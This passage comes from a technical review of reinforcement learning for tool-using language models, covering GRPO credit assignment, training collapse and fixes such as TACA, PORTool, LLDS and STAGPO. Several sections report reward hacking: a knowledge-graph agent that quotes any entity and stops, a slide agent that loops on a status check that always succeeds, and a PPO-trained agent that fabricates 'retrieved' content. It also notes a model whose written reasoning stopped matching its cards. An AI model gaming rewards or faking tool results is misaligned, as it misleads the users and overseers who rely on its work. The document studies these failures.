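A negative total doesn't necessarily make the model call its tool less. In the example, each rollout ends with an answer, so the correct rollouts make one call each and the incorrect one makes three. The advantages of the four first calls sum to +1.22, while the second and third calls in the incorrect rollout get −1.22 each. The update therefore discourages repeat calls more than first calls, which fits the stable tool-use rate.

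A negative total also doesn't explain by itself why the code got worse. Once the model has started a call, it chooses between different pieces of code, and lowering the advantage of all of them by the same amount favours none of them on average. It does add noise, because each update makes whatever code the model happened to write less likely. Incorrect rollouts also had more tool tokens per turn in 173 of the first 200 batches, while accuracy was still improving. The imbalance may contribute to the decay, but it doesn't cause an immediate decline.

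### Long rollouts and repeated attempts

The study's loss averages over all tokens, as DAPO's does, which gives longer rollouts more influence on the update. In the example above, suppose each correct rollout has 300 tokens and the incorrect one has 2,000. Averaging within each rollout first, as plain GRPO does, gives a tool credit of +0.092, while averaging over all tokens gives −0.034.

If $L_i$ is the length of rollout $i$ and $c_i$ its tool credit per token, the difference between the two averages is

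$$C_{\text{token}}-C_{\text{rollout}}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(L_i,c_i)}{\operatorname{mean}(L_i)}$$

The covariance is negative when longer rollouts tend to have lower credit. In the 500-step run, weighting by length turned positive tool credit negative in 73.6% of batches and did the opposite in 1%. The researchers compared the two weightings on the same rollouts but don't report a run that trained with equal weights, so it is unclear whether equal weights would have prevented the decay.

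Failed calls make incorrect rollouts longer. At step 500, the model made another call in the next turn 89.4% of the time after a failed first call and 11.9% of the time after a successful one. The median number of tokens it wrote after the first call was 2,048 if the call failed and 107 if it succeeded. If a retry works but the final answer is wrong, GRPO penalises the retry too.

Retries were more common in incorrect rollouts for all four models the researchers tested. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rates were 60.6% in incorrect rollouts and 36.0% in correct ones. This makes cause and effect hard to separate. Worse code leads to more retries, which make the total credit more negative, so the negative credit could be partly a result of the decay.

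### TACA: correcting credit at the tool call

The study's remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), adds three things to multi-turn GRPO. The first, advantage projection, raises the advantage of every tool token in a group by

$$b=\max(-\bar A_{\text{tool}},\,0)$$

where $\bar A_{\text{tool}}$ is the average advantage of those tokens. In the example, the average is −98/380, or −0.26, so $b$ is 0.26. Tool tokens in correct rollouts then get +1.07 and those in the incorrect rollout get −0.97, which makes the total zero. A call in a correct rollout keeps the same lead over a call in an incorrect one.

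Advantage projection also works as a small tool bonus, because it gives the extra 0.26 to the marker that opens a call but not to the one that opens an answer. This would be a problem if the tool weren't useful and its credit were therefore negative.

The second part, decision contrast, can push in either direction. It compares the average reward of the rollouts that used a tool, $\bar R_T$, with that of direct answers, $\bar R_D$ (here, rollouts without a tool call):

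$$U=\frac{n}{n+\eta}\,(\bar R_T-\bar R_D)$$

Here $n$ is the number of rollouts in the smaller set, and $\eta$ reduces the effect when $n$ is low. TACA adds a multiple of $U$ to the advantage of the markers that open tool calls and subtracts it from the advantage of the markers that open direct answers.

Suppose one of three tool-using rollouts and four of five direct answers are correct, and $\eta$ is 1. Then $U$ is 0.75 × (0.333 − 0.8), or −0.35, which favours direct answers. GRPO already makes a similar comparison, but decision contrast applies it specifically to the tokens where the model chooses between using a tool and answering directly.

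The third part, supervised replay, stores tool calls from rollouts that reached a correct final answer and trains the model to write them again in the same context. It stores these calls whether or not the code ran, so some may have failed. Each update reuses up to 32 stored turns.

The researchers tested TACA on models they trained on MATH, a different problem set from the one in the 500-step run. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

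| Model | Multi-turn GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.6 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.6 | 15.2 |

TACA also raised the smallest Qwen model's success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 56.8% to 67.2%. On programming problems, the average score rose from 42.0 to 53.7. Much of that gain comes from one of the four sources of problems, where the score rose from exactly 25 to exactly 50, which suggests that this source contributed very few problems.

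Removing any one part from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's training lowered its average accuracy by about three points, to 30.3% without projection, 30.6% without contrast and 30.2% without replay. Training with any two parts therefore improved accuracy by less than two points over multi-turn GRPO, while training with all three improved it by 4.6. The parts may reinforce each other, but the study used a single training seed, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

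A bigger weakness is that the researchers don't report repeating the 500-step run with TACA. Their detailed comparison of tool use covers only the first 100 steps on MATH, which is too short to show whether TACA prevents a decline that began after step 200.

That comparison includes a real collapse to direct answers. The other method was ReTool, an earlier way of teaching models to use code. The figures are for Qwen2.5-1.5B over the first 100 steps, and the last two rows follow from the study's other measurements.

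| | ReTool | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 49.2% | 48.1% |
| Tool-use rate | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Calls that ran successfully | 79.5% | 86.3% |
| Accuracy of tool-using rollouts | 28% | 55% |
| Accuracy of direct answers | 49% | 25% |

The ReTool model almost stopped using Python, even though its prompt required at least one call. Before training, the prompt with the tool had lowered the model's test accuracy from 21.0% to 5.5%, so avoiding Python was likely to improve its accuracy. ReTool and TACA reached similar accuracy during training, but TACA scored higher on the tests, at 33.2% against 28.6%.

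### When training discourages a necessary step

Training can also discourage a step that every correct answer needs. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PORTool*, prove that this can happen under GRPO. Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout contains the step and $q$ the probability that such a rollout is correct. Rollouts without the step are never correct. The step becomes less likely if

$$(1-pq)\,L_c<p\,\big[(1-q)L_w-L_\neg\big]$$

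The three $L$ terms are averages of one divided by the rollout's length. $L_c$ covers correct rollouts, $L_w$ incorrect rollouts that contain the step, and $L_\neg$ rollouts without it. The theorem assumes that:

- every rollout earns either 1 or −1, and both outcomes occur;
- every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, divided by the rollout's length;
- a softmax controls the probability of taking the step, and the update is small.

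If all rollouts are equally long, the condition can't hold, because the left side is positive and the right side is negative. This agrees with the share equation, since rollouts with the step sometimes succeed and those without it never do. The problem only arises when incorrect rollouts that contain the step are much shorter than the others.

Suppose half of all rollouts contain the step and 20% of those are correct. Correct rollouts and rollouts without the step take 1,000 tokens. Incorrect rollouts with the step take 200, perhaps because the model makes the right search and then answers too soon. The left side of the condition is then 0.0009 and the right side is 0.0015, so the step becomes less likely. If the short rollouts took 400 tokens instead, the right side would be 0.0005 and the step would become more likely.

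The theorem therefore describes a different problem from the one in the Python run. It applies only when the loss divides by the length of each rollout and some incorrect rollouts are very short. In the Python run, the loss averaged over all tokens, and long incorrect rollouts made the tool credit negative. Switching from one loss to the other could fix one problem and introduce the other.

PORTool addresses this problem by comparing different next steps from the same point. Its rollouts share their early steps and then branch into a tree, whereas AXPO resamples only failed calls. A step's score depends mainly on whether any rollout that continues from it succeeds. If the best outcomes of competing steps are equal, PORTool compares their average outcomes instead, so that one lucky success doesn't decide the comparison. It also gives a small reward for well-formed calls that run.

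A step's final advantage combines a comparison of whole rollouts with a comparison of the alternatives at a branch. A good search can therefore get a higher advantage than a bad one, even if many of the rollouts that follow the good search fail.

Wu and colleagues trained models on 3,072 real questions to a virtual assistant, using 21 tools such as weather, maps and flight searches. With Qwen2.5-7B, PORTool answered 52.0% of test questions correctly, compared with 46.1% for GRPO and 47.6% for GRPO with a similar reward for well-formed calls. It also needed slightly fewer steps with tool calls, 3.1 per question instead of 3.3. With Qwen3-1.7B, PORTool answered 46.6% correctly, compared with 39.1% for GRPO and 42.8% for GRPO with the well-formed-call reward.

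These results are good evidence that comparing steps helps, but they don't show that the theorem's condition occurs in practice. Wu and colleagues don't report the probability of necessary steps during GRPO training, or the lengths needed to check the condition.

### When right and wrong answers both become less likely

Search agents can fail in a way that the tool-use rate doesn't show. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine, following the setup of Search-R1 (Jin and colleagues, 2025). The reward eventually dropped to zero in all four models trained with GRPO.

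They trace this to lazy likelihood displacement, in which training fails to make correct responses more likely or even makes them less likely. A correct response shows it if

$$\sum_t\big[\ln\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)-\ln\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)\big]\le\epsilon$$

where $y_t$ is what the model writes in turn $t$ and $\epsilon$ is close to zero or negative. According to the paper's ICML 2026 abstract, incorrect responses also stagnate or become less likely. The probability has to go somewhere, and the model increasingly spreads it over other text, including nonsense.

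In the run described in most detail, the likelihood of correct responses at first stayed flat while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, it fell slowly while the reward kept rising. Then it dropped sharply, the updates became very large, and training collapsed. Entropy also rose steeply, but response length and the share of valid searches barely changed, so the model was not searching less.

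Part of the cause is that correct and incorrect rollouts often start with the same good search. By step 140, about 60% of incorrect rollouts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct rollout. GRPO rewards the search in the correct rollout and penalises it in the incorrect one. If every rollout in a group starts with the same query and all tokens have equal weight, these effects cancel out, which could explain why the likelihood stagnates.

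Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to unlikely text in incorrect rollouts. Training on an unlikely token changes a softmax model more than training on one it was almost certain to write. Incorrect rollouts can therefore have an outsized effect, which spreads to correct rollouts with similar internal representations. As correct responses also become less likely, the model produces more unlikely text, and the next updates do more damage.

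They tested this on the first 50 training questions, leaving out those whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. For each question, they made a single GRPO update, measured how the likelihood of the correct responses changed, and reset the model. At checkpoints from steps 120 to 140, the update made correct responses less likely on more than half of the questions. This is strong evidence that GRPO can lower the likelihood of correct responses, which it is supposed to reinforce.

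The repair, LLDS, adds a penalty when a response becomes less likely. For each token $k$ in a turn, let $\Delta_k$ be the fall in its log-probability since the model sampled the rollout. The penalty for the turn is

$$P=\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_k\Delta_k>0\Big]\sum_k\max(\Delta_k,0)$$

If one token falls by 0.3 and another rises by 0.1, the whole turn has become less likely and the penalty is 0.3. If the other token rises by 0.4 instead, there is no penalty. LLDS applies only to rollouts with an advantage of zero or more, so the model can still learn to avoid wrong answers.

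Training collapsed at about step 220 instead of step 200 with a penalty weight of 0.01, and stayed stable beyond step 500 with a weight of 0.2. The table gives average exact-match accuracy, in per cent, on seven question-answering benchmarks. The PPO and GRPO scores come from the original Search-R1 study, and the GRPO scores are from the best checkpoints before collapse.

| Model | PPO | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
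|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Base | 30.3 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 32.5 | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 43.1 | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 38.5 | 39.6 | 48.3 |

The smaller base model tended to search only once. A variant of LLDS, which protects the final answer less than the reasoning and searches, raised the model's score to 44.0%.

The gains are large, and they required no extra reward for useful searches. But they don't prove that falling likelihood is the root cause of collapse, because the penalty also limits how much the model can change in each batch. Comparing this penalty with a stronger KL penalty would help separate the two explanations.

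Deng and colleagues, citing the original Search-R1 study, report that training was steadier with PPO than with GRPO. However, PPO's best checkpoint scored about a point lower than GRPO's on three of the four models. PPO may be steadier because its value model can give a good search and a later mistake different advantages. PPO can still collapse in some ways. Wei and colleagues used it to train a card-playing model, and the model's written thoughts stopped matching the cards.

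### When control tokens take over

A model can also produce useless output because a few tokens become too likely. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies control tokens, which mark where a tool call begins or a turn ends. The researchers trained two small Qwen models on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model uses several tools over a long conversation.

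At first, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote well-formed tool calls and ordinary replies. Later, stray control tokens appeared in its replies. Eventually, most outputs contained only the marker that opens a tool call, followed by the marker that ends the turn. Its accuracy on BFCL-V3 fell from 3.5% before training to zero afterwards, and Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

Results on ACEBench, another test of tool use, are the best evidence that the model kept its underlying ability. With the call format from training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 31.6% before GRPO and zero after it. With a different format, it scored 26.0% before and 24.8% after. The model could still choose tools about as well as before, but the training format triggered the broken output. It hadn't learned anything useful either, since it did no better than before GRPO in either format.

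Lazy likelihood displacement and control-token spikes can both end in unusable text and a reward near zero. In the search agents, entropy rose and the text became increasingly random, while in the BFCL-V3 runs the model kept repeating the same few tokens. The two problems can overlap, because a spike in the probability of the wrong token makes the right token less likely. Changing the call format is a useful test, since performance should largely recover if a control-token spike is the cause.

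The most effective fixes alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. One version collects the questions on which every rollout fails and trains the model on their correct solutions. A second version also trains the model on comments, written by a language model, about what went wrong in the rollouts. The table gives average accuracy on BFCL-V3, in per cent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
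|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GRPO only | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Cold start on BFCL-V3 examples, then GRPO | 17.3 | 0.0 |
| GRPO alternating with correct solutions | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| GRPO alternating with correct solutions and comments | 25.8 | 19.5 |

A cold start protected one model but not the other, so showing a model good calls only at the start of training may not be enough. Mixing correct solutions into the GRPO groups didn't work for either model, and neither did giving hints during rollouts.

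Alternating the two kinds of training also made the models more dependent on one format. On ACEBench with the unfamiliar format, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 26.0% before training. It scored 8.8% after training with correct solutions and 12.0% when the training also included comments. Hao and colleagues' repair therefore works best when the model will use the same call format after training.

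## Knowledge-graph search: what happens when tool use itself is rewarded

If rewarding correct answers doesn't make a model use its tools well, a designer can reward the tool use itself. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, tried several such rewards on a model that searches a knowledge graph. Most of the rewards fixed one problem, but then another appeared.

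A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities. Sun and Kazakov used part of Freebase, with 2.6 million entities and 8.3 million links. They took their questions from Complex WebQuestions, where most answers lie several links away from the starting point. In *Search-on-Graph-R1*, Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026) trace the search for one of the Complex WebQuestions questions: "What is the state capital where the major export is Apple trees?" The search starts at the entity Apple Tree, passes through an unnamed node that ties the parts of a fact together, reaches Washington, and ends at its capital, Olympia.

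Sun and Kazakov's model searches the knowledge graph with four commands. Two list the relations (kinds of link) that lead out of or into an entity. The other two list the entities at the far end of a chosen relation. The model can use the tool for up to five turns. It has to work with entity codes such as m.0d3k14, and a query with the wrong entity or relation returns an empty list with no explanation.

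Sun and Kazakov gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a cold start on 5,000 example rollouts, which a program had built from known correct paths, then trained it with GRPO in groups of eight. The table gives results on 3,531 test questions. An answer counts as "correct through the tool" if it matches the right answer exactly and contains an entity that the tool returned.

| Reward | Exact match | Correct through the tool | Calls per question |
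|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.0% | none | 0 to 1 |
| Answer and individual steps | 32.5% | 0.03% | 1.0 |
| Variety of commands, step 100 | 32.2% | 3.0% | 2.3 |
| Variety of commands, stronger KL penalty | 38.4% | 3.8% | 3.0 |
| Quoting retrieved entities, step 250 | 39.5% | 9.6% | 3.0 |
| Quoting retrieved entities, step 300 | 0.0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Self-distillation, then variety of commands | 40.0% | 5.8% | 3.0 |

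### From rewarding answers to rewarding calls

The simplest design gave half its reward for an exact match with the right answer and half for word overlap with it. By the end of training, the model produced no validly formatted outputs on the test. A second version, which rewarded only exact matches and had a much weaker KL penalty, failed in the same way, although 36% of its outputs contained the right answer somewhere.

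Sun and Kazakov blame the rarity of rewards. After the cold start, the model made almost five calls per question and got about 0.1% of answers right. At that rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would contain an exact match. Rare rewards explain the second version's result better than the first's, because the first version also gave partial credit for word overlap.

An outcome reward can work on a knowledge graph if the model sometimes succeeds from the start. Sun and colleagues rewarded an exact match only if the model had called the tool at least once and ended its answer cleanly, and they deducted a little for long searches. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got about a third of Complex WebQuestions right before training. It reached 63.0% with GRPO alone and 88.7% with a cold start followed by GRPO. Their tool was also easier to use, because it returned names alongside the codes and could look up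 several entities at once.

Sun and Kazakov's next reward design gave equal weight to the final answer, valid command syntax, the use of a relation on the known correct path, and agreement between the model's reasoning and its next call. Accuracy rose to 32.5%, but the model now made one call per question, always to the command that lists an entity's outgoing relations. That command is the only one that never returns an empty list, but it can rarely provide the answer on its own because it lists relations and the answer is an entity. Of the 3,531 answers, one was both correct and taken from the tool.

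The syntax score was the fraction of calls that were valid, so a single valid call earned the full score, and further calls could lower it but not raise it. The model came to make that one call routinely, but with 16 attempts at each of 500 questions, it solved no more of them with the tool than without it.

To get the model to use its results, Sun and Kazakov then rewarded varied and successful calls:

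$$r=0.25\,r_{\text{answer}}+0.5\,r_{\text{variety}}+0.25\,r_{\text{non-empty}}$$

Here $r_{\text{variety}}$ is the share of the four commands that the rollout uses, and $r_{\text{non-empty}}$ is the share of calls that return a result. A rollout that uses all four commands, gets a result each time and then answers wrongly earns about 0.75. A correct direct answer, which in this section means one with no tool call, earns only 0.25.

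By step 100, the model was making 2.3 calls per question and sometimes using what it found. By step 150, its format had drifted and it was writing calls inside its reasoning section. By step 200, the program that runs the tool could no longer parse the calls, and by step 250, accuracy was close to zero and the output had become repetitive. If calls that don't run earn nothing, the model was losing reward as well as accuracy, so this looks like a training failure rather than reward hacking.

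Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.25 kept the model closer to the format it had learned in the cold start. Training stayed stable past step 400, and accuracy reached 38.4% with the same reward. But results didn't improve steadily across five weights between 0.001 and 0.25, so a stronger penalty isn't reliably better.

### Quote and stop

The next run started from this stable model. Sun and Kazakov replaced the reward for non-empty results with one for quoting them:

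$$r_{\text{quote}}=\frac{\text{calls that return an entity found word for word in the answer}}{\text{all calls}}$$

This worked at first. The share of correct answers that the model reached by using the tool rose at every checkpoint, from 3.8% to 9.6% of all answers over 250 steps, while calls per question stayed at 3.0.

The improvement was smaller than it looks. Correct answers that quoted the tool rose from 133 to 338, but other correct answers fell from 1,218 to 1,054, so the total grew by only 41. The measure also overlaps with the reward, because both depend on whether a retrieved entity appears in the answer.

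Between steps 250 and 300, exact-match accuracy fell from 39.5% to zero, the share of correct answers obtained through the tool also fell to zero, and the model went from three calls per question to one. Sun and Kazakov repeated the run with four seeds. Each peaked between steps 200 and 250 and had an exact-match score of zero by step 300.

The paper's hypothesis is that the model learned to make one call, copy any entity from the result into its answer, and stop. The reward formula makes this plausible. Suppose the model can't answer a question. If it makes three calls with two different commands and quotes nothing, it earns 0.25 for variety. If it makes one call and quotes an entity from the result, it earns 0.125 for variety and 0.25 for quoting, or 0.375 in total.

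On a question it can answer, the same three calls followed by a correct answer that quotes one of them would earn 0.58. The incentive to quote and stop therefore exists mainly on questions the model gets wrong, which were still about 60% of the test at step 250. The habit could then have spread to the rest. (If the three calls used three different commands, they would tie with quote-and-stop on the failed questions. But Sun and Kazakov measured a variety score of 0.51 at step 300, about twice what one call should earn by their formula, so the code may have made stopping early more attractive than this example suggests.)

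Copying an arbitrary entity explains why most answers became wrong, but it doesn't fully explain an exact-match score of zero. At step 300, 12.1% of the model's answers still contained the right answer, down from 46.1%. None of these matched it exactly, so they must have included extra text, such as other entities or a longer name.

The total reward was highest at step 300, just after accuracy had reached zero, which is a clear case of reward hacking. But by step 400, the scores for variety and quoting had both fallen from about 0.51 to about 0.09, so the model was failing on these proxy measures as well as on accuracy.

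### Training on its own successes

The most accurate 7-billion-parameter model came from self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own successful rollouts. Sun and Kazakov took the stable model from the run with the stronger KL penalty and had it answer the training questions. They kept the 14,082 rollouts, about half, that had an exact match, a quoted tool result and a valid format. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these rollouts, then trained it with GRPO and the reward for varied commands.

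After 500 steps, the model reached 40.0% exact match and made three tool calls per question. Across four seeds, accuracy averaged 40.2% with a standard deviation of about half a point. The model also used what it retrieved, since with 16 attempts per question it solved 48.0% of a sample of 200 questions with the tool and 36.5% without it.

The remedy improved stability more than accuracy. Continuing GRPO from the stable model, without fine-tuning on its successes, gave 39.4% accuracy. Self-distillation also produced fewer correct answers through the tool than the quoting reward had at its peak (5.8% compared with 9.6%).

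About half of the training rollouts passed the filter for correct answers that quoted a tool result, but on the test questions the same model produced such answers only 3.8% of the time. The model may have memorised much of its training set, or the filter may have been looser than the paper describes. In either case, the model could have learned more from the successful rollouts about the format of a good search than about how to find new answers.

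### Are uninformative errors the cause?

Sun and Kazakov argue that the interface makes this tool unusually hard to learn. At least 99% of the faulty calls in their runs returned an empty list, which gives the model no information about what went wrong, whereas a Python error identifies the line that failed. The model must also copy meaningless codes from one call to the next and use relation names it has rarely seen in ordinary text.

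GPT-4o's results suggest that the interface is hard to use. With the same commands and no special training, it included the correct answer in its response to only 6.2% of 500 questions. In about 78% of 200 sampled cases, it said it couldn't retrieve what it needed.

But a hard interface isn't necessarily the cause of the collapse. Sun and Kazakov tested this directly by replacing the empty lists with messages indicating whether the entity was missing or the relation was unavailable. Under the quoting reward, both seeds still collapsed by step 150, earlier than in the main runs. The test is imperfect because the messages also gave the model more text to quote.

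Changing the reward worked better. When the model had to make two different calls that returned results before it was rewarded for quoting, none of three seeds collapsed during runs of 300, 350 and 400 steps. This is good evidence that the quote-and-stop collapse came from rewarding a single call. The tests used only 200 questions, but that is enough to distinguish a working model from one that scores zero.

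Error messages may still help the model learn. With the reward for varied commands, they raised peak accuracy from 34.0% to 37.0% in one run and 36.5% in another. These gains are six and five more correct answers out of 200, so they could easily be noise.

Correcting only one kind of mistake doesn't help much either. When Sun and Kazakov substituted the correct relation in every call, accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Substituting correct entities instead raised it by 0.4. The gain from correcting relations was small even though, among 818 failures in which the self-distilled model got nothing useful from the graph, about 70% of the first queries were within one character of a correct relation name. Sun and Kazakov didn't correct relations and entities together, so the model may often need both corrections.

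Another system used the same four commands and the same set of questions without collapsing. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes KG-R1, which trains Qwen2.5-3B with a variant of GRPO and returns an error message when a query fails. Its accuracy rose steadily to 65.3%, by a more lenient measure than exact match. Unlike the first system, KG-R1 also assigns credit to each turn separately and adds a bonus to the reward if the correct entity appears anywhere in the retrieved results, so its stability can't be attributed to the error messages alone.

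KG-R1 also shows that the training method matters when calls earn rewards. When PPO replaced GRPO, the model started making up "retrieved" content in the expected format, which earned the reward, and accuracy fell to 35.7%.

Sun and Kazakov didn't train the same model with the same rewards on Python or web search, so their experiments can't show that knowledge graphs are harder to learn than other tools. They rely on other people's experiments for that comparison. Some of their designs changed the KL penalty or the starting model along with the reward, and most of the others ran with only one seed.

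The quote-and-stop result covers one model, one question set and one interface. Sun and Kazakov also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 40.2%, but they used the reward for varied commands, so that run doesn't show whether a larger model would avoid the collapse.

In a test with Llama-3.1-8B-Base, the model instead stopped using the tool and answered directly. After fine-tuning on the self-distilled rollouts, it used the tool on 44.4% of questions. That fell to 0.1% after 50 steps of GRPO and to zero after 100, while accuracy rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. Sun and Kazakov don't explain this result, which is surprising if the reward was the same as in the Qwen version, since a rollout without calls would then give up three-quarters of the possible reward.

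### A status check that always succeeds

Another agent settled on a call that did nothing at all. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, used GRPO to teach Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to make slide presentations with 14 tools, which include web search, slide editing and a command that reviews the current deck. The paper gives the reward for each action as

$$r_{\text{step}}=Q_{\text{new}}-Q_{\text{old}}+r_{\text{action}}$$

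where $Q$ is the quality of the deck on a scale from 0 to 1. The term $r_{\text{action}}$ is +0.01 for a successful action and −0.02 for a failed one, with a larger bonus for finishing the deck.

After 200 training steps, the model completed 95.8% of its presentations, with an average quality of 0.724. By step 300, quality had fallen to zero. The model took two useful actions and then called the review command for the remaining 33 turns. At step 1,000, it called the command on all 35 turns and made no slides. Because the review command always succeeds, the model still received a reward of 0.01 per turn, or 0.35 in total.

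The changes in quality add up to the final quality, so a deck that scored 0.724 would earn about twice as much reward as the loop. But making slides carries a risk of failure, and the penalties in training, 1 for a failed call and 2 for an unreadable one, were much larger than the 0.01 bonus. Avoiding them may have mattered more than collecting the bonus. The average training reward kept rising while the model stopped making slides.

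Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame the bonus, the lack of a KL penalty and the use of only two rollouts per group, but they didn't vary these factors separately, so the relative importance of each is unclear. When two rollouts in a group earn different rewards, their advantages are always +1 and −1, so a difference of 0.01 has as much effect as a difference of 1. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam suggest penalizing status checks or reducing the reward for repeated ones, which would remove the easy bonus but still leave the review command as a way to avoid penalties.

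### Repeated calls without a bonus

Models also make pointless calls when the reward gives no credit for them. In *Not Every User Says It All*, conversational agents book restaurants, hotels and trains for simulated customers in the ToolWOZ tasks. Under plain GRPO, roughly 70% of dialogues contained an exactly repeated call. These dialogues reached the 16-turn limit 77–84% of the time, compared with 27–41% for the others, and scored 35–38, compared with 53–61.

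The repeats probably contributed to this by using up turns. But difficult bookings also take longer and give the model more chances to repeat itself, so the gap overstates the harm the repeats caused.

The study's remedy, State-Grouped Policy Optimization (STAGPO), adds a comparison between individual turns to GRPO. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and what its last calls returned. The trainer then finds turns from different rollouts that share the same situation and computes

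$$A_{i,t}=A_i+\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{G_{i,t}-\bar G}{\sigma},\,-3,\,3\right),\qquad G_{i,t}=0.95^{\,T_i-t}R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $T_i$ is its number of turns, $\bar G$ is the average of $G$ over the matching turns, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of rewards in the original group. A full reward that arrives five turns later counts as 0.77, and one that arrives ten turns later counts as 0.60. A turn that wastes time therefore scores lower than one that makes progress from the same point, even if both dialogues succeed.

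In the test with a 2-billion-parameter model and customers whose replies were partly inaudible, STAGPO completed 76.8% of bookings. GRPO completed 62.5% from the same cold start and 72.0% without a cold start. Asking the agent to describe the situation in writing didn't help unless the trainer also used that description to compare turns. STAGPO didn't reduce the number of exact repeat calls, but fewer dialogues ran out of turns, so the agent apparently got better at moving on after a repeated call.

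## PyVision-RL and ASTER: keeping many rounds of interaction

Some tasks need a long exchange between a model and its tool, in which the model uses each result to choose its next call. Two projects from February 2026 found that reinforcement learning can shorten this exchange, a problem both call interaction collapse. In *PyVision-RL*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models that write Python code to examine images and videos. Without a countermeasure, the number of calls per question quickly fell to a low level as the model moved towards direct answers, meaning rollouts without a tool call.

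In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve competition mathematics with a Python interpreter. After a collapse, these models reason at length in text and then run trivial code to check the result. The tool-use rate can therefore stay high while interaction with the interpreter shrinks to a single round.

### Paying for every call

Both PyVision models start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. PyVision-Image receives the image directly and can also process it in Python. For PyVision-Video, the video is available only inside the Python program, so the model has to write code that selects frames and displays them. If it answers without doing this, it is guessing, because it hasn't received any frames.

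PyVision-Image had a cold start on 7,000 example rollouts from GPT-4.1, all with correct answers and at least two rounds of tool use. Zhao and colleagues then used an accumulative tool reward:

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+0.1\,n\cdot\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{acc}}=1]$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of tool calls. Training allowed up to four turns. A rollout with four calls earns more on average than a direct answer if it succeeds at least 71% as often. Pixel Reasoner's curiosity bonus stops once enough rollouts use the tool, but this one never does.

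Suppose a group has four correct rollouts with 0, 0, 2 and 4 calls. The mean reward is 1.15 and the standard deviation 0.166.

| Calls | Reward | Advantage in standard GRPO | Advantage without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.90 | −0.15 |
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.90 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 1.2 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 1.4 | +1.51 | +0.25 |

In standard GRPO, a wrong answer gets an advantage of −1 if half the group is right and no answer earns a bonus. The correct direct answers in the table get almost the same penalty, although they missed a bonus of only 0.2 or 0.4. Zhao and colleagues don't divide by the group's standard deviation, which reduces the penalty for the direct answers to 0.15, compared with 0.5 for the wrong answer.

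They also select which rollouts to train on:

1. The trainer samples eight rollouts for each of 32 questions, twice as many questions as it needs.
2. It discards rollouts in which the code timed out or crashed, and groups in which all rewards are equal.
3. It ranks the remaining groups by the standard deviation of their rewards and keeps the top half of the original number.

The ranking protects short correct answers. If all eight rollouts are correct and make between zero and four calls each, the standard deviation of their rewards is at most 0.2, compared with at least 0.33 in a group with both right and wrong answers. Mixed groups therefore always rank above all-correct groups, which only fill leftover places. A correct answer with no calls can still fall below the mean in a mixed group, for example when six other rollouts are correct with four calls each and one is wrong.

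Discarding crashed rollouts probably also helps to preserve tool use, because the model isn't penalised for code that fails to run. *VTool-R1* (2025) reports an experiment in which penalising failed calls drove the tool-use rate to zero. It also reports that an extra reward for successful calls with a correct answer taught the model to trigger the success signal without doing useful work.

### Did the payments improve accuracy?

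With the accumulative reward, the number of calls rose throughout training, and rose faster with a limit of four turns than with two. The effect on accuracy is less clear. The table gives the average percentage score on seven image benchmarks, calculated from the paper's detailed results. The cold-started model scored 54.1%.

| Run | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
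| Full method | 57.7 | 57.6 | 59.8 | 61.6 |
| No tool reward | 58.3 | 58.7 | 59.2 | not reported |
| Two turns instead of four | 57.5 | 57.9 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| Dividing by the standard deviation | 58.0 | 57.6 | 57.7 | not reported |
| No ranking of groups | 56.8 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The run without the tool reward led the full method at steps 300 and 400 but trailed it by 0.6 points at step 500. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward helps late in training. They may be right, but that lead could easily be noise, and they don't report the comparison at step 600, where it would matter most. At step 500, the full method was ahead on all three visual search benchmarks but behind on two of the four mathematics benchmarks. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found with Mini-o3 that bonuses greatly raised tool use but hardly changed accuracy.

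The finished models nevertheless did well. PyVision-Image outscored Qwen2.5-VL-7B on V\* (88.7% vs. 78.5%) and WeMath (47.7% vs. 34.6%). The gain was smaller on TIR-Bench, which requires several rounds of tool use (19.8% vs. 16.0%).

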